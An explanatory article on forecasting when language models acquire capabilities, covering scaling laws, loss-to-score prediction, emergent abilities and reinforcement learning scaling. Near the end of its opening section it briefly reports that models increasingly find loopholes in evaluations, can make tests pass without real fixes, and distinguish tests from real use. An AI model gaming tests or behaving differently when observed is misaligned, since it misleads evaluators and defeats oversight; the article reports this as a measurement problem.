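# Predicting when a new language model will acquire a capability, and why saturated and gamed benchmarks make it hard

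## What does it mean to predict a capability?

Capability forecasting means estimating, before a developer trains or releases an AI model, what the model will be able to do. Most of the work concerns large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Developers then turn these models into assistants that answer questions, write code and operate other software. In this field, a capability is something a model can do reliably under stated conditions.

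Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, so developers want to forecast what the money will buy. Evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, need forecasts to have hard enough tests ready when a model arrives. Governments face what the survey calls an "evidence dilemma", because rules that come too early may be useless or harmful, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave a society exposed. A late forecast makes this worse, since safeguards and legislation take time to prepare and nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights (the learned numbers that make it up). Some developers have also promised stronger safeguards at set levels of ability, called capability thresholds, and such a promise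 is hard to keep if a model reaches a threshold unexpectedly.

### How developers make a language model

The process starts with pretraining. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps. A developer gathers trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) of text and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, which can number from millions to more than a trillion, so that the model gives a slightly higher probability to the token that actually came next. For a large commercial model, this can take months. The resulting model is good at continuing text but not yet much use as an assistant.

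Post-training is all the training after pretraining. Developers fine-tune the model on instructions paired with good answers, or on worked chains of reasoning. They also train it to give answers that people prefer. Where a program can check the result, as in mathematics and code, they let the model attempt problems and reinforce the attempts that pass.

The remaining factor is elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing time people use to bring out what a model can do. An agent, for instance, is a language model inside a harness, which is ordinary code that calls the model in a loop, runs the commands it writes and feeds back the results. A model that fails at a task in a chat window can succeed in a good harness, with no change to its weights.

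The best-understood predictions concern pretraining alone, but pretraining accounts for less of the progress than it used to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing when the model is used. Earlier improvements came largely from bigger models, more data and more computing in pretraining.

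### Scores stand in for capabilities

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, and SWE-bench asks a model for a code change that repairs a reported problem in a real software project. The usual score is accuracy, the share of tasks the model gets right. Because a model chooses its words partly at random, researchers also use pass@K, the share of tasks on which at least one of K attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

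1 − (1 − p)^K

A model that fixes a bug one time in five on a single attempt has an 89% chance of fixing it at least once in ten attempts. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that this kind of estimate depends almost entirely on two assumptions, that the attempts are independent and that something can pick out the correct one. If all ten attempts share the same misconception, they are no more likely to succeed than one.

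Either way, the score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the ability of interest. *ECBD* (2024), a paper on benchmark design, notes that evaluators often cannot observe a capability directly and have to gather indirect evidence of it. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) observes that one broad knowledge benchmark may mix recall of facts, common-sense judgement and multi-step reasoning. Two models with the same score may therefore be good at different things.

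*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses a definition from philosophy in which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". This definition distinguishes competence (having the ability) from performance (showing it on some occasion). Success on a fair test is good evidence of the ability, but failure is weaker evidence of its absence, because the cause may be a clumsy prompt, a missing tool or too little time.

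### Why loss is predictable

Researchers are best at forecasting pretraining loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. To calculate it, they take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token in a test text, then average the results, so a lower loss means better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). At a probability of one tenth, the loss would be 2.30 nats.

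In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues showed that this number falls along a regular curve as developers scale up a model. In its simplest form the curve, called a scaling law, is

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in training, which researchers count in FLOPs. For the usual kind of model, they estimate it as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. L(C) is the loss of a model trained with that much compute. E is the irreducible loss, the level that L(C) approaches as compute grows. No model can predict text perfectly, because many sentences could continue in several ways. A sets the size of the part of the loss above E, and α sets how fast that part shrinks. Researchers train a number of small models, fit E, A and α to the measured losses, and use the fitted curve to predict the loss of a much larger model.

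Subtracting E and taking logarithms gives log(L − E) = log A − α·log C, a straight line with a shallow slope, which forecasters extend to predict the loss at higher compute. With α = 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, ten times the compute removes about 21% of the loss above the floor, and removing half of that loss takes about 1,000 times the compute.

The Marin team trained a family of models called Delphi partly to test how well a scaling law predicts loss, and registered its forecast before the largest run. That run used 10^23 FLOPs to train a model with 25 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. The forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss and used 300 times less compute than the run, according to the page for a smaller member of the family, Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*. The result is impressive, but the formula alone does not explain it. *Meta Models*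 (2026), an outside analysis, puts Marin's average error over the seven larger Delphi runs at 0.018 nats. A standard scaling law fitted to 81 smaller runs for that analysis missed by 0.149 nats, about eight times as much.

The three fitted numbers are specific to one way of building models, and they are easy to get wrong. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that as compute budgets grow, model size should grow much faster than the amount of data. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the analysis with larger models and a more careful setup, and found that the two should grow at the same rate. They tested this by training the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, which outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on the same compute (recounted in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026). In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that careless tuning can hide the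 law. They saw no curve when they tried only four combinations of training settings at each model size, but got an accurate one with 256. Even then, independent fits that agreed near the data diverged further away from it, mostly because their estimates of E differed.

There is no settled explanation of why loss behaves so regularly. The blog post *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) offers the intuition that a model first learns correlations that occur all the time, then rarer and more complicated ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* turns a similar idea into a toy model. If the error left after learning the m most important patterns shrinks as m^(−r), and the number of patterns learned grows as C^γ, then the remaining error shrinks as C^(−rγ), which is a power law. Real networks may not work this way, but the toy model shows how many small acquisitions can add up to a smooth curve,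 even if each one is abrupt.

Because loss is an average, it is also an imperfect measure of capability. The few tokens that determine whether a bug fix works contribute almost nothing to an average over a large body of text, and *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that the average hides information about particular tasks for this reason. Lourie and colleagues hold that models with equal loss have similar capabilities as long as their pretraining data is the same, and that changing the data breaks this link. A loss measured at the end of pretraining also doesn't account for the post-training and tools added later.

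So a forecaster who wants a task score has to predict the loss first, and then predict the score from the loss. The second prediction is easy to get wrong. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that predicted accuracy is very sensitive to small errors in predicted loss, and some scores show emergence, meaning they stay near chance in smaller models and rise sharply in larger ones.

### Three forecasts under one name

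People use "predicting capabilities" for at least three different activities, and evidence for one often gets borrowed for another.

A *recipe forecast* predicts a planned model's score from its size, data and training method. In Delphi, for example, Marin Community forecast results this way on MMLU and on two tests of programming and school mathematics. A recipe forecast has no date, and it can be checked only if someone trains the model.

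A *score-date forecast* is a prediction of when some model, from any developer, will reach a given score. A scaling law alone is not enough to predict that date, because the date depends on how much developers spend, how quickly chips and training methods improve, and what somebody invents in post-training. Forecasters usually extend the trend in scores from models already released.

A *real-world forecast* is a prediction of when a model will be able to do something outside the test. It needs a date and a reason to think that the model's test score reflects its performance outside it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" in which results on pre-release tests often seem to overstate practical usefulness, because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real tasks.

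For fixing software bugs, the recipe forecast might be that the model a company plans to train in March will fix 80% of the bugs in a particular test set. The score-date forecast might be that some model will fix 95% of them by the end of the year. The real-world forecast might be that a software firm can leave its bug reports to a model overnight. A good fit on small models supports the recipe forecast but gives very little support to the real-world forecast.

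### Turning "can fix software bugs" into a testable claim

To be checkable, a forecast has to specify the task, the success rate, the elicitation method (such as the prompts and tools used), the cost and the date. "Language models will be able to fix software bugs" cannot be scored, because someone could count it as true when a model repairs a missing bracket or as false when any bug defeats a model.

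The task includes the source of the bugs and the rule for calling one fixed. A typing error in a student's exercise is easier to fix than a fault that appears only when two parts of a large system run at once. The bugs should also be newer than the model, or the published repairs may be in its training data, a problem called contamination. The success rate matters too, because a model that fixes half of all bugs is a useful helper, but unsupervised work requires a rate much closer to 100%.

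Specifying elicitation means stating which tools the model gets, whether a person may help, and how many attempts count. The number of attempts affects both how high the score is and how predictable it is. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fitted a curve like the one for loss to pass@K and found that its floor sank as K rose, to practically nothing at about 100 attempts. Elicitation matters most for negative forecasts. "No model will manage this by June" can't be settled unless the forecaster says how hard somebody must try, because a better harness might always turn a failure into a success. The claim should also include cost, because a hundred attempts cost about a hundred times as much as one, and a repair that costs more than a programmer's time is of little practical interest.

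A testable version, with invented numbers, might read:

> By 30 June 2027, at least one model on public sale will fix 90% of a random sample of 300 bugs, all reported in ten named open-source projects after the model's release. The model gets the project's code, a command line, one attempt per bug, no human help and at most $5 of computing per bug. A fix counts if the project's tests pass and a maintainer who does not know its origin would accept it.

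Two people who disagree about AI could bet on this prediction. They should agree that the measured rate decides the bet, because with 300 bugs, luck alone can move the measured rate of a model whose true rate is 90% by about three points either way.

Even a carefully worded prediction faces two difficulties. First, the forecaster has to predict the score months ahead, for a model that does not exist yet and may get training and tools that nobody has tried. Second, somebody has to decide whether to trust the score. The tests may have become too easy to separate good models from better ones, or a model may have made them pass without fixing anything. In either case, a forecaster could predict the score exactly and still be wrong about whether the model can fix bugs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has become more common for models to find loopholes in evaluations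 and to distinguish a test from real use.

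## Can test scores be predicted from training compute?

Researchers can often predict a large model's test score to within a few points, provided smaller models already beat guessing on the test and the developer trains the large model in the same way. The best-known early case is GPT-4. OpenAI's 2023 report on the model describes fitting a power law to smaller models' results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and predicting GPT-4's result from models that used 1,000 times less compute. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) notes that the average followed a smooth trend even though results on individual problems sometimes got worse as models grew. The forecast covered only some of the problems, and *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025)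 reports that OpenAI did not manage to predict the score on the full set.

### Two steps, and how errors grow

The usual method has two steps: forecast the loss, then convert it into a score with a second curve, also fitted to small models.

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, trained a "ladder" of 16 small models for this purpose. Their first curve is

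L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the researchers fit the other five numbers separately for each test. The formula treats size and data separately because developers now train many models on far more data than is optimal for the compute, so two models with the same compute can have different losses. The loss here reflects how much probability the model gives to the correct answer to each test question, rather than its average performance on general text.

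The second curve is a sigmoid, which has the shape of a stretched S:

Acc(L) = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

At very high loss, accuracy is close to b, roughly the score from guessing. The ceiling is a + b, L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between b and a + b, and k sets the steepness of the curve.

A small error in the predicted loss can become a large error in the predicted score. Suppose an invented test has four options per question, so that b = 0.25 and a = 0.75, with k = 6 and L₀ = 1. If the forecaster predicts a loss of 1.05 and the true loss is 1.00, the predicted score is 57% and the true score is 62.5%. At a loss of 1.6, the same error of 0.05 changes the predicted score by only half a percentage point, because the curve is nearly flat there. The forecast is therefore most sensitive to errors in predicted loss where scores are improving fastest. The estimated steepness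 may also be wrong, since small models that are all on the flat part of the curve give little information about the slope further along.

Both problems affected the ladder's forecast for ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the predicted loss was 7.0% too high. Even with the true loss, the second curve would have given a score 7.6% too low. Together the errors produced a forecast of 51.5%, but the model scored 61.9%. On Social IQa, a test about everyday social situations, the two errors partly cancelled, leaving a final error of 2.0%. A forecast can therefore be fairly accurate even when neither step is, which is a reason to check each step separately.

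### Other ways to draw the curve

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs*, kept the two steps but replaced the sigmoid with a straight line:

score = w₀ + w₁·L

They fitted the line only to checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) that scored at least five points above guessing. They also tried a sigmoid, but it predicted less well. A straight line can be right only over a limited range, because it eventually predicts scores above 100%, but it has just two numbers to fit.

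Xu and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty of predicting test scores to averaging. If a question has a single correct answer, the model's chance of producing it is e^(−loss), using the model's loss on that answer. Suppose one question has a loss of 0.1 and another a loss of 2.3. The model will get the first right about 90% of the time and the second about 10% of the time, for an average score of 50%. A forecaster who averages the losses first gets 1.2 and so predicts a score of e^(−1.2), or about 30%. The error is smaller when the questions are about equally hard.

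So Xu and colleagues sort the questions before they fit anything. Each small model answers every question 100 times, and an algorithm groups questions whose success rates rise in a similar way from the smallest model to the largest. For each group they fit

score(C) = g + (1 − g)·e^(−a·C^(−b) − c)

Here g is the guessing rate, and c keeps the maximum score below 100% because some questions are ambiguous or have wrong answer keys. The method drops the groups of questions that show no usable trend and extrapolates the rest. It then uses results from existing models to convert the score on the remaining questions into a score on the whole test. On BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, only 53% of the questions were kept, yet the final forecast was off by less than half a point.

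Krajewski and colleagues leave out the loss and fit accuracy to compute directly:

−ln(Q) = A / C^α

Q is accuracy, and A and α are specific to each test. Scores on multiple-choice tests are first rescaled so that guessing counts as zero. The law applies to models trained with the same ratio of tokens to parameters, which was set at 20 in this study. The largest of the 130 models trained for the study had 17 billion parameters.

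If α = 0.1 and a model scores 0.40, then −ln(Q) is 0.916. Ten times the compute multiplies this by 10^(−0.1), or 0.794, reducing it to 0.728, so the accuracy rises to e^(−0.728), or about 0.48. On a test with four options per question, this corresponds to a rise in the raw score from 55% to 61%. A hundred times the compute gives a rescaled accuracy of about 0.56. Each further tenfold increase adds a little less, and reaching 0.90 would take about 2.5 billion times the original compute. These forecasts also depend on an accurate estimate of α, since an α of 0.12 would raise the forecast at a hundred times the compute to 0.59.

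| Study | Fitted on | Predicted | Error on the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 12 models, 43 million to 3 billion parameters | Models with 7 and 13 billion parameters | At most 5% and 10% of the true score |
| Bhagia and colleagues | 16 models, 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters | Models with 7 and 13 billion parameters | 3.8 and 4.2 points on average, 11.1 at worst |
| Xu and colleagues | 8 models, from 122 million parameters | A model with 70 billion parameters | 1.55 points on average, 2.68 at worst |
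| Krajewski and colleagues | Training runs of up to 6×10^21 FLOPs | Runs with up to 6.7 times that compute | 2.0 points on average, 5.6 at worst |

These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because the methods were tested on different benchmarks and extrapolated over different ranges of compute. The 13-billion-parameter model that Bhagia and colleagues predicted used about 200 times the compute of their largest ladder run, while Chen and colleagues extrapolated about tenfold. The range strongly affects accuracy. When Bhagia and colleagues cut the ladder from 3.2% of the 7-billion-parameter model's compute to 0.1%, the error on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, rose from 1.3% to about 12%.

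Researchers disagree about whether to predict the score directly or to predict the loss first and then the score from the loss. Krajewski and colleagues compared the two approaches and found an average error of 2.0% of the true score for their direct formula and 6.4% to 6.7% for two-step methods. Xu and colleagues also got poor results from a two-step method, which missed by 5.29 points on average. But when Bhagia and colleagues merged their own two steps into one formula, it did worse on four of eight tests. This is probably because the merged formula had seven free parameters fitted to only 16 models, while the Krajewski formula had two fitted to dozens of training runs. If so, having few parameters to fit and a consistent series of small models matters more than the choice between one step and two.

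These results also rely partly on hindsight. Bhagia and colleagues predicted the scores of models that already existed, and they preferred the loss on correct answers partly because it predicted MMLU best on those same models. Using loss on general web text would have cut the error for the 7-billion-parameter model on ARC-Challenge from 16.9% to 1.4%, but it would have made the MMLU forecasts worse. Before the large run, a forecaster could not have known for sure which loss to use for which test. Bhagia and colleagues also left out two tests from the standard suite, BoolQ and Winogrande, because scores on them did not rise steadily across the ladder.

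### Many tasks do not follow a smooth curve

How often would a forecaster meet such tests? Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues and plotted scores against loss. Only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. They sorted the other 28 into five kinds of irregular scaling:

- **Inverse:** scores fall as the loss improves.
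- **Nonmonotonic:** scores change direction, for example by rising and then falling.
- **Noisy:** scores improve, but with so much scatter that the curve is hard to fit.
- **Trendless:** scores show no clear relation to loss.
- **Breakthrough:** scores stay flat and then rise steeply, for reasons that researchers still argue about.

The choice of validation text, on which the loss is measured, can also change which models look better. Models trained on different data need a common validation text because losses on different texts are not comparable. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two large collections of text, C4 and RedPajama, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. The RedPajama models reached good scores sooner as the loss fell when it was measured on C4, but the C4 models looked better when it was measured on code in 100 programming languages. The models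 and their test scores were the same in both comparisons, so a developer using this method to choose training data could pick either collection depending on the validation text, a seemingly minor choice.

The 39% comes from one set of experiments, and other experiments on the same tests can give different results. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scaled irregularly in the Gadre study but smoothly in a later one that offered more answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in the Gadre study but not in the later one, because the later study's models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal it. Some of the irregularity therefore comes from how researchers run the test, and better experiments could remove it. But a forecaster still has to show that a particular test scales smoothly before relying on a curve for it.

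Fluctuations in the loss late in training give some warning that a forecast will be poor. Bhagia and colleagues measured these fluctuations over the last ten checkpoints of their largest ladder model. Across ten tests, the more the loss fluctuated, the worse the second curve predicted the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy (a correlation of 0.82). Fluctuations were small on MMLU and HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, and both forecasts were accurate.

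### Better scoring, learned predictors and fixed data

One remedy is to change how the test is scored. In the usual multiple-choice format, the model is given all the options and picks a letter, and models with fewer than several billion parameters mostly guess. Bhagia and colleagues instead compared the probabilities the model assigned to each full answer, which shows progress even in small models. Their prediction of 51.3% on MMLU for the larger model was only 0.3 points off, but it applies to this easier format and does not predict the score in the letter format. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues conclude from the literature that choosing the metric carefully reduces irregular scaling but does not eliminate it.

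*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* replaces the formula with a small neural network trained on the histories of 144 open training runs. The network predicts a model's later scores from the model's earlier scores and the probabilities it gives to individual tokens. After seeing the first 20% of a run, the network missed by an average of 1.99 points across 66 tasks. The sigmoid method missed by 3.56 points, even though it was given the true later loss. The network also gives a range for each forecast, and the ranges meant to contain 80% of the outcomes contained 77.6%.

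Much of the network's improvement over the sigmoid seems to come from using the test score's own history. On MMLU, a version of the network with no token information had an error of 2.11 points, compared with 2.02 for the full version and 3.57 for the sigmoid. The network can help a developer decide whether to continue a run, but it has no history to use until training of the large model has started.

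The reversals that Lourie, Hu and Cho found involved changes in training data, so forecasts may be more reliable when the data is fixed. Lourie and colleagues base their claim that models with equal loss have similar capability largely on work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) found that, with fixed data, the link between loss and capability holds across changes in model size, architecture and training settings. When Lourie and colleagues checked this on a few tasks, two different architectures fell on the same curve of accuracy against loss, although the models had at most 134 million parameters.

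Xu and colleagues found exceptions among models that shared the same training data. At equal loss, smaller models sometimes outscored larger ones on a benchmark called CEval. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, models trained with a gradually falling learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) did worse at equal loss than models trained with a constant one. So fixed data make it easier to predict scores from loss, but model size and the learning rate schedule can still affect the result. Developers also change their data between models, since better data is one of the main ways to improve a model. Chen and colleagues partly dealt with this by predicting separate losses for different kinds of text, such as code and mathematics, and using a small neural network to convert those losses into scores. This method predicted most scores to within 10% across different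 mixtures of code and general text.

### Forecasting reinforcement learning

Almost all of this evidence covers only pretraining. Krajewski and colleagues acknowledge that later training can change the scores and may require new formulas. The largest gap in the evidence is reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that makes a model more likely to repeat successful attempts.

Its scaling laws are newer and researchers have tested them over shorter distances. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) fitted the success rate R to reinforcement learning compute C with another sigmoid:

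R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply it improves. They fitted this curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours (hours on one AI chip) of training for a model with 8 billion parameters, then continued training to 100,000. The later results closely followed the prediction. When they repeated a shorter version of the run three times, the estimated ceilings varied by about 0.02.

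The ceiling depends on the training recipe, sometimes on details that look trivial. For one recipe, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods did better than others at low compute but worse at high compute, so a developer who compares methods only on short runs, without fitting curves, may choose the wrong one.

Khatri and colleagues mainly forecast scores on 1,000 mathematics questions held out from the training set, which are much easier to predict than scores on a new kind of task. In some runs that used few problems per training step, scores on other tests stalled while the held-out score kept rising.

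Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested whether the forecasts held outside the training subject. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics and another on mathematics plus some programming. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, which used nearly twice the compute. The forecasts held up well for mathematics and for the average over all tests, but were less reliable for coding and planning.

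Over the first 200 steps, the sigmoid was often almost indistinguishable from a simpler law in which the score rises by a fixed amount each time compute doubles. Afterwards, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the simpler law, while the one also trained on programming levelled off as the sigmoid predicted. The early data did not clearly show which would happen. Because the simpler law has no ceiling, the two forecasts differ more the further they are extended.

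In at least one subject, mathematics, a larger model's performance can also be forecast from smaller models. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports fitting a scaling law to models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and extending it to one with 72 billion. Larger models generally learned more from the same compute, but with diminishing returns. At first the 32-billion-parameter model was ahead of the 72-billion-parameter one, because the same compute allowed more training steps on the smaller model.

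Forecasts also depend on the choice of metric. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which studied agents other than language models, found that average reward was too uneven to extrapolate. Elo rating, a score best known from chess, rose steadily with the logarithm of compute and supported forecasts up to a hundredfold increase in compute. Forecasters still have to work out what an agent with a given rating can do, which is again the problem of the second step.

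It is still unsafe to apply a forecast for one base model to another. Cheng and colleagues gave the same mathematics problems to models from two families, Qwen and Gemma. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tests one improved while the other got worse.

Test scores also depend on how much compute a model uses when answering. Krajewski and colleagues extended their formula to repeated attempts at HumanEval problems. They found that −ln(pass@k) falls roughly as a power of the number of attempts, and falls faster for models with more training compute. The extended formula's predictions were off by 2.8 points on average on held-out results. The formula covers separate attempts by pretrained models, not models that reason at length or work through a task with tools. Reinforcement learning can also change how much repeated attempts help. Cheng and colleagues found that it most often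 raised the success rate on a single attempt but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. On a planning puzzle called BoxNet, where the original model rarely succeeded, reinforcement learning raised both figures for Qwen, from 3.8% to 9.9% on one attempt and from 34% to 51% on 1,024.

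## Do capabilities appear suddenly?

Some test scores jump even though the models improve gradually, because the scoring rule gives no credit for partial progress. This explains many of the sudden gains that researchers reported in the early 2020s, but not all. In small models, which researchers can train many times, some abilities do appear abruptly, and partly by chance.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) started the debate by calling an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. A forecaster who plots only the smaller models' scores sees a flat line near the guessing rate and has no trend to extend. For example, on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, until the version with 13 billion parameters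 did much better. Google's LaMDA models followed the same pattern but jumped at 68 billion parameters. The size at which an ability emerges therefore depends on more than the task, and Wei and colleagues expected that better training data could lower it.

People can also wrongly conclude from flat scores that scaling up won't help. Even at 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the reason. Google later scaled PaLM, a model of the same general design, to 540 billion parameters, and it did better than guessing.

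### How a scoring rule can create a jump

A year later came a reply from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They pointed out that the tests with sudden jumps mostly mark each answer simply right or wrong. Suppose an answer is L tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is

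accuracy = p^L

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

As per-token accuracy rises, the number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but the score for whole answers stays low and then climbs steeply. Small tests exaggerate this effect. At a per-token accuracy of 0.50, the model gets about one answer in a thousand right, so it will most likely score zero on a 100-question test and seem to have no ability.

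Schaeffer and colleagues tested this with GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the same answers by the number of edits needed to correct them, the jump disappeared and the models improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict rule but generated more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. Accuracy also fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts, although the independence assumption is not literally true.

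They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, for which Wei had compiled a list of emergent abilities. Over 92% of these appeared under two scoring rules: exact match, and multiple-choice grading that counts only whether the right option got the highest probability. That figure is weak evidence, since both are common ways to score a test. Rescoring is a more direct check. On tasks where LaMDA's score had jumped under multiple-choice grading, the jump disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer. The researchers also produced jumps deliberately. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the images reconstructed to within a chosen error, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.

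Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They warned in 2022 that exact-match scoring can hide gradual improvement, and on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks they found that the loss improved in small models whose scores were still flat. They considered this explanation incomplete because it did not predict the scale at which a score would rise sharply.

### When only the whole answer counts

Partial credit helps forecasters, but a partly correct answer is often worthless to the user. A bank transfer goes to the wrong account even if nine of the ten digits in the account number are correct, and a bug fix with one wrong character may not run. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Wei made this objection about arithmetic, where only the right answer matters. For such tasks, a jump in the strict score is also a jump in usefulness, even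 if nothing abrupt happened inside the model.

A sharp jump in a score can still be predictable. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo treat sharpness and unpredictability as separate properties. If per-token accuracy p follows a smooth trend, a forecaster can extend the trend and predict the score on answers of L tokens as p^L. But long answers magnify small errors in the forecast. For an answer of 100 tokens, a per-token accuracy of 0.99 gives a score of 37%, and 0.995 gives 61%, so an error of half a percentage point in per-token accuracy can become an error of 24 points in the score.

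Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the reply doesn't explain how to predict which measures will improve abruptly, or when. Alex Tamkin of Anthropic agreed that splitting tasks into steps was informative, but said that some jumps remain even with one-step predictions or continuous measures. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, but stated that they were not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

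Researchers also need to know what to measure. Wei stresses in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that developers do not specify emergent abilities during pretraining, when the only objective is to predict the next word. A finer scoring rule can reveal gradual progress only on a task that somebody has thought to test.

### Why wrong answers make multiple-choice scores hard to predict

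On multiple-choice tests, the model does not have to produce a long answer without a mistake, yet these scores are also hard to forecast. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the problem through the calculation that turns a model's loss into a score. They used five families of models and twelve benchmarks. For each question, the calculation is:

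1. Take the model's loss on the correct answer.
2. Convert the loss back into a probability, e^(−loss). This is the probability of the correct answer among everything the model could have written.
3. Divide by the total probability of the listed options, which gives the correct answer's share among those options.
4. Score the question 1 if the correct option has the largest share, and 0 otherwise.

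After each step, the researchers measured how closely the result for each question correlated with training compute across the models in a family. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions at step 1. Step 2 left the rank correlations unchanged because it does not alter the order of the models. The share of questions above 0.75 fell to about 40% at step 3 and fell further at step 4. Other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

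Most of the damage occurs at step 3, where the wrong options enter the calculation. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.4, leaving 0.6 for the three wrong options. The model answers correctly if each wrong option gets 0.2 but incorrectly if one of them gets the full 0.6, even though the loss on the correct answer is the same in both cases.

A model can give the correct answer a higher probability than a smaller model does and still choose the wrong one. In an invented example with two options, a small model gives the right option a probability of 0.02 and the wrong one 0.01, with the rest going to other text. A larger model gives them 0.04 and 0.05. The loss on the correct answer falls from 3.91 to 3.22, but the larger model picks the wrong option. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options tend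 to rise together as compute increases, presumably because better models are better at predicting what a plausible answer looks like. But for any given probability on the correct answer, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

Averaging over many questions does not solve this. A model might assign the correct answer a probability of 0.35 on each of two questions. If the strongest wrong option has a probability of 0.30 on both, the model answers both correctly. If that option has 0.10 on one question and 0.50 on the other, the average is still 0.30, but the model answers only one correctly. A forecaster therefore needs to predict the probabilities of specific wrong answers on individual questions, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether anyone can do this accurately.

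These results also weaken the case for the 2023 paper's remedy, because they show that a score can be smooth and still hard to predict. The Brier score had removed LaMDA's jumps, but it also depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options, so it tracked compute no better than the shares from step 3, and sometimes slightly worse.

Forecasts of whole-test scores can still be accurate, as Bhagia and colleagues' prediction for MMLU showed. A curve fitted to small models already reflects how the wrong options usually affect scores, and it works as long as that effect continues in larger models. The 2024 study explains why this isn't guaranteed.

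### Loss thresholds

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) argued that some jumps remain when the scoring rule changes. They trained more than 30 models with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, all on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and plotted scores on 12 tests against pretraining loss. On eight of the tests, scores improved from the beginning as the loss fell. On MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics), a Chinese translation of GSM8K and the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, regardless of model size, and then rose.

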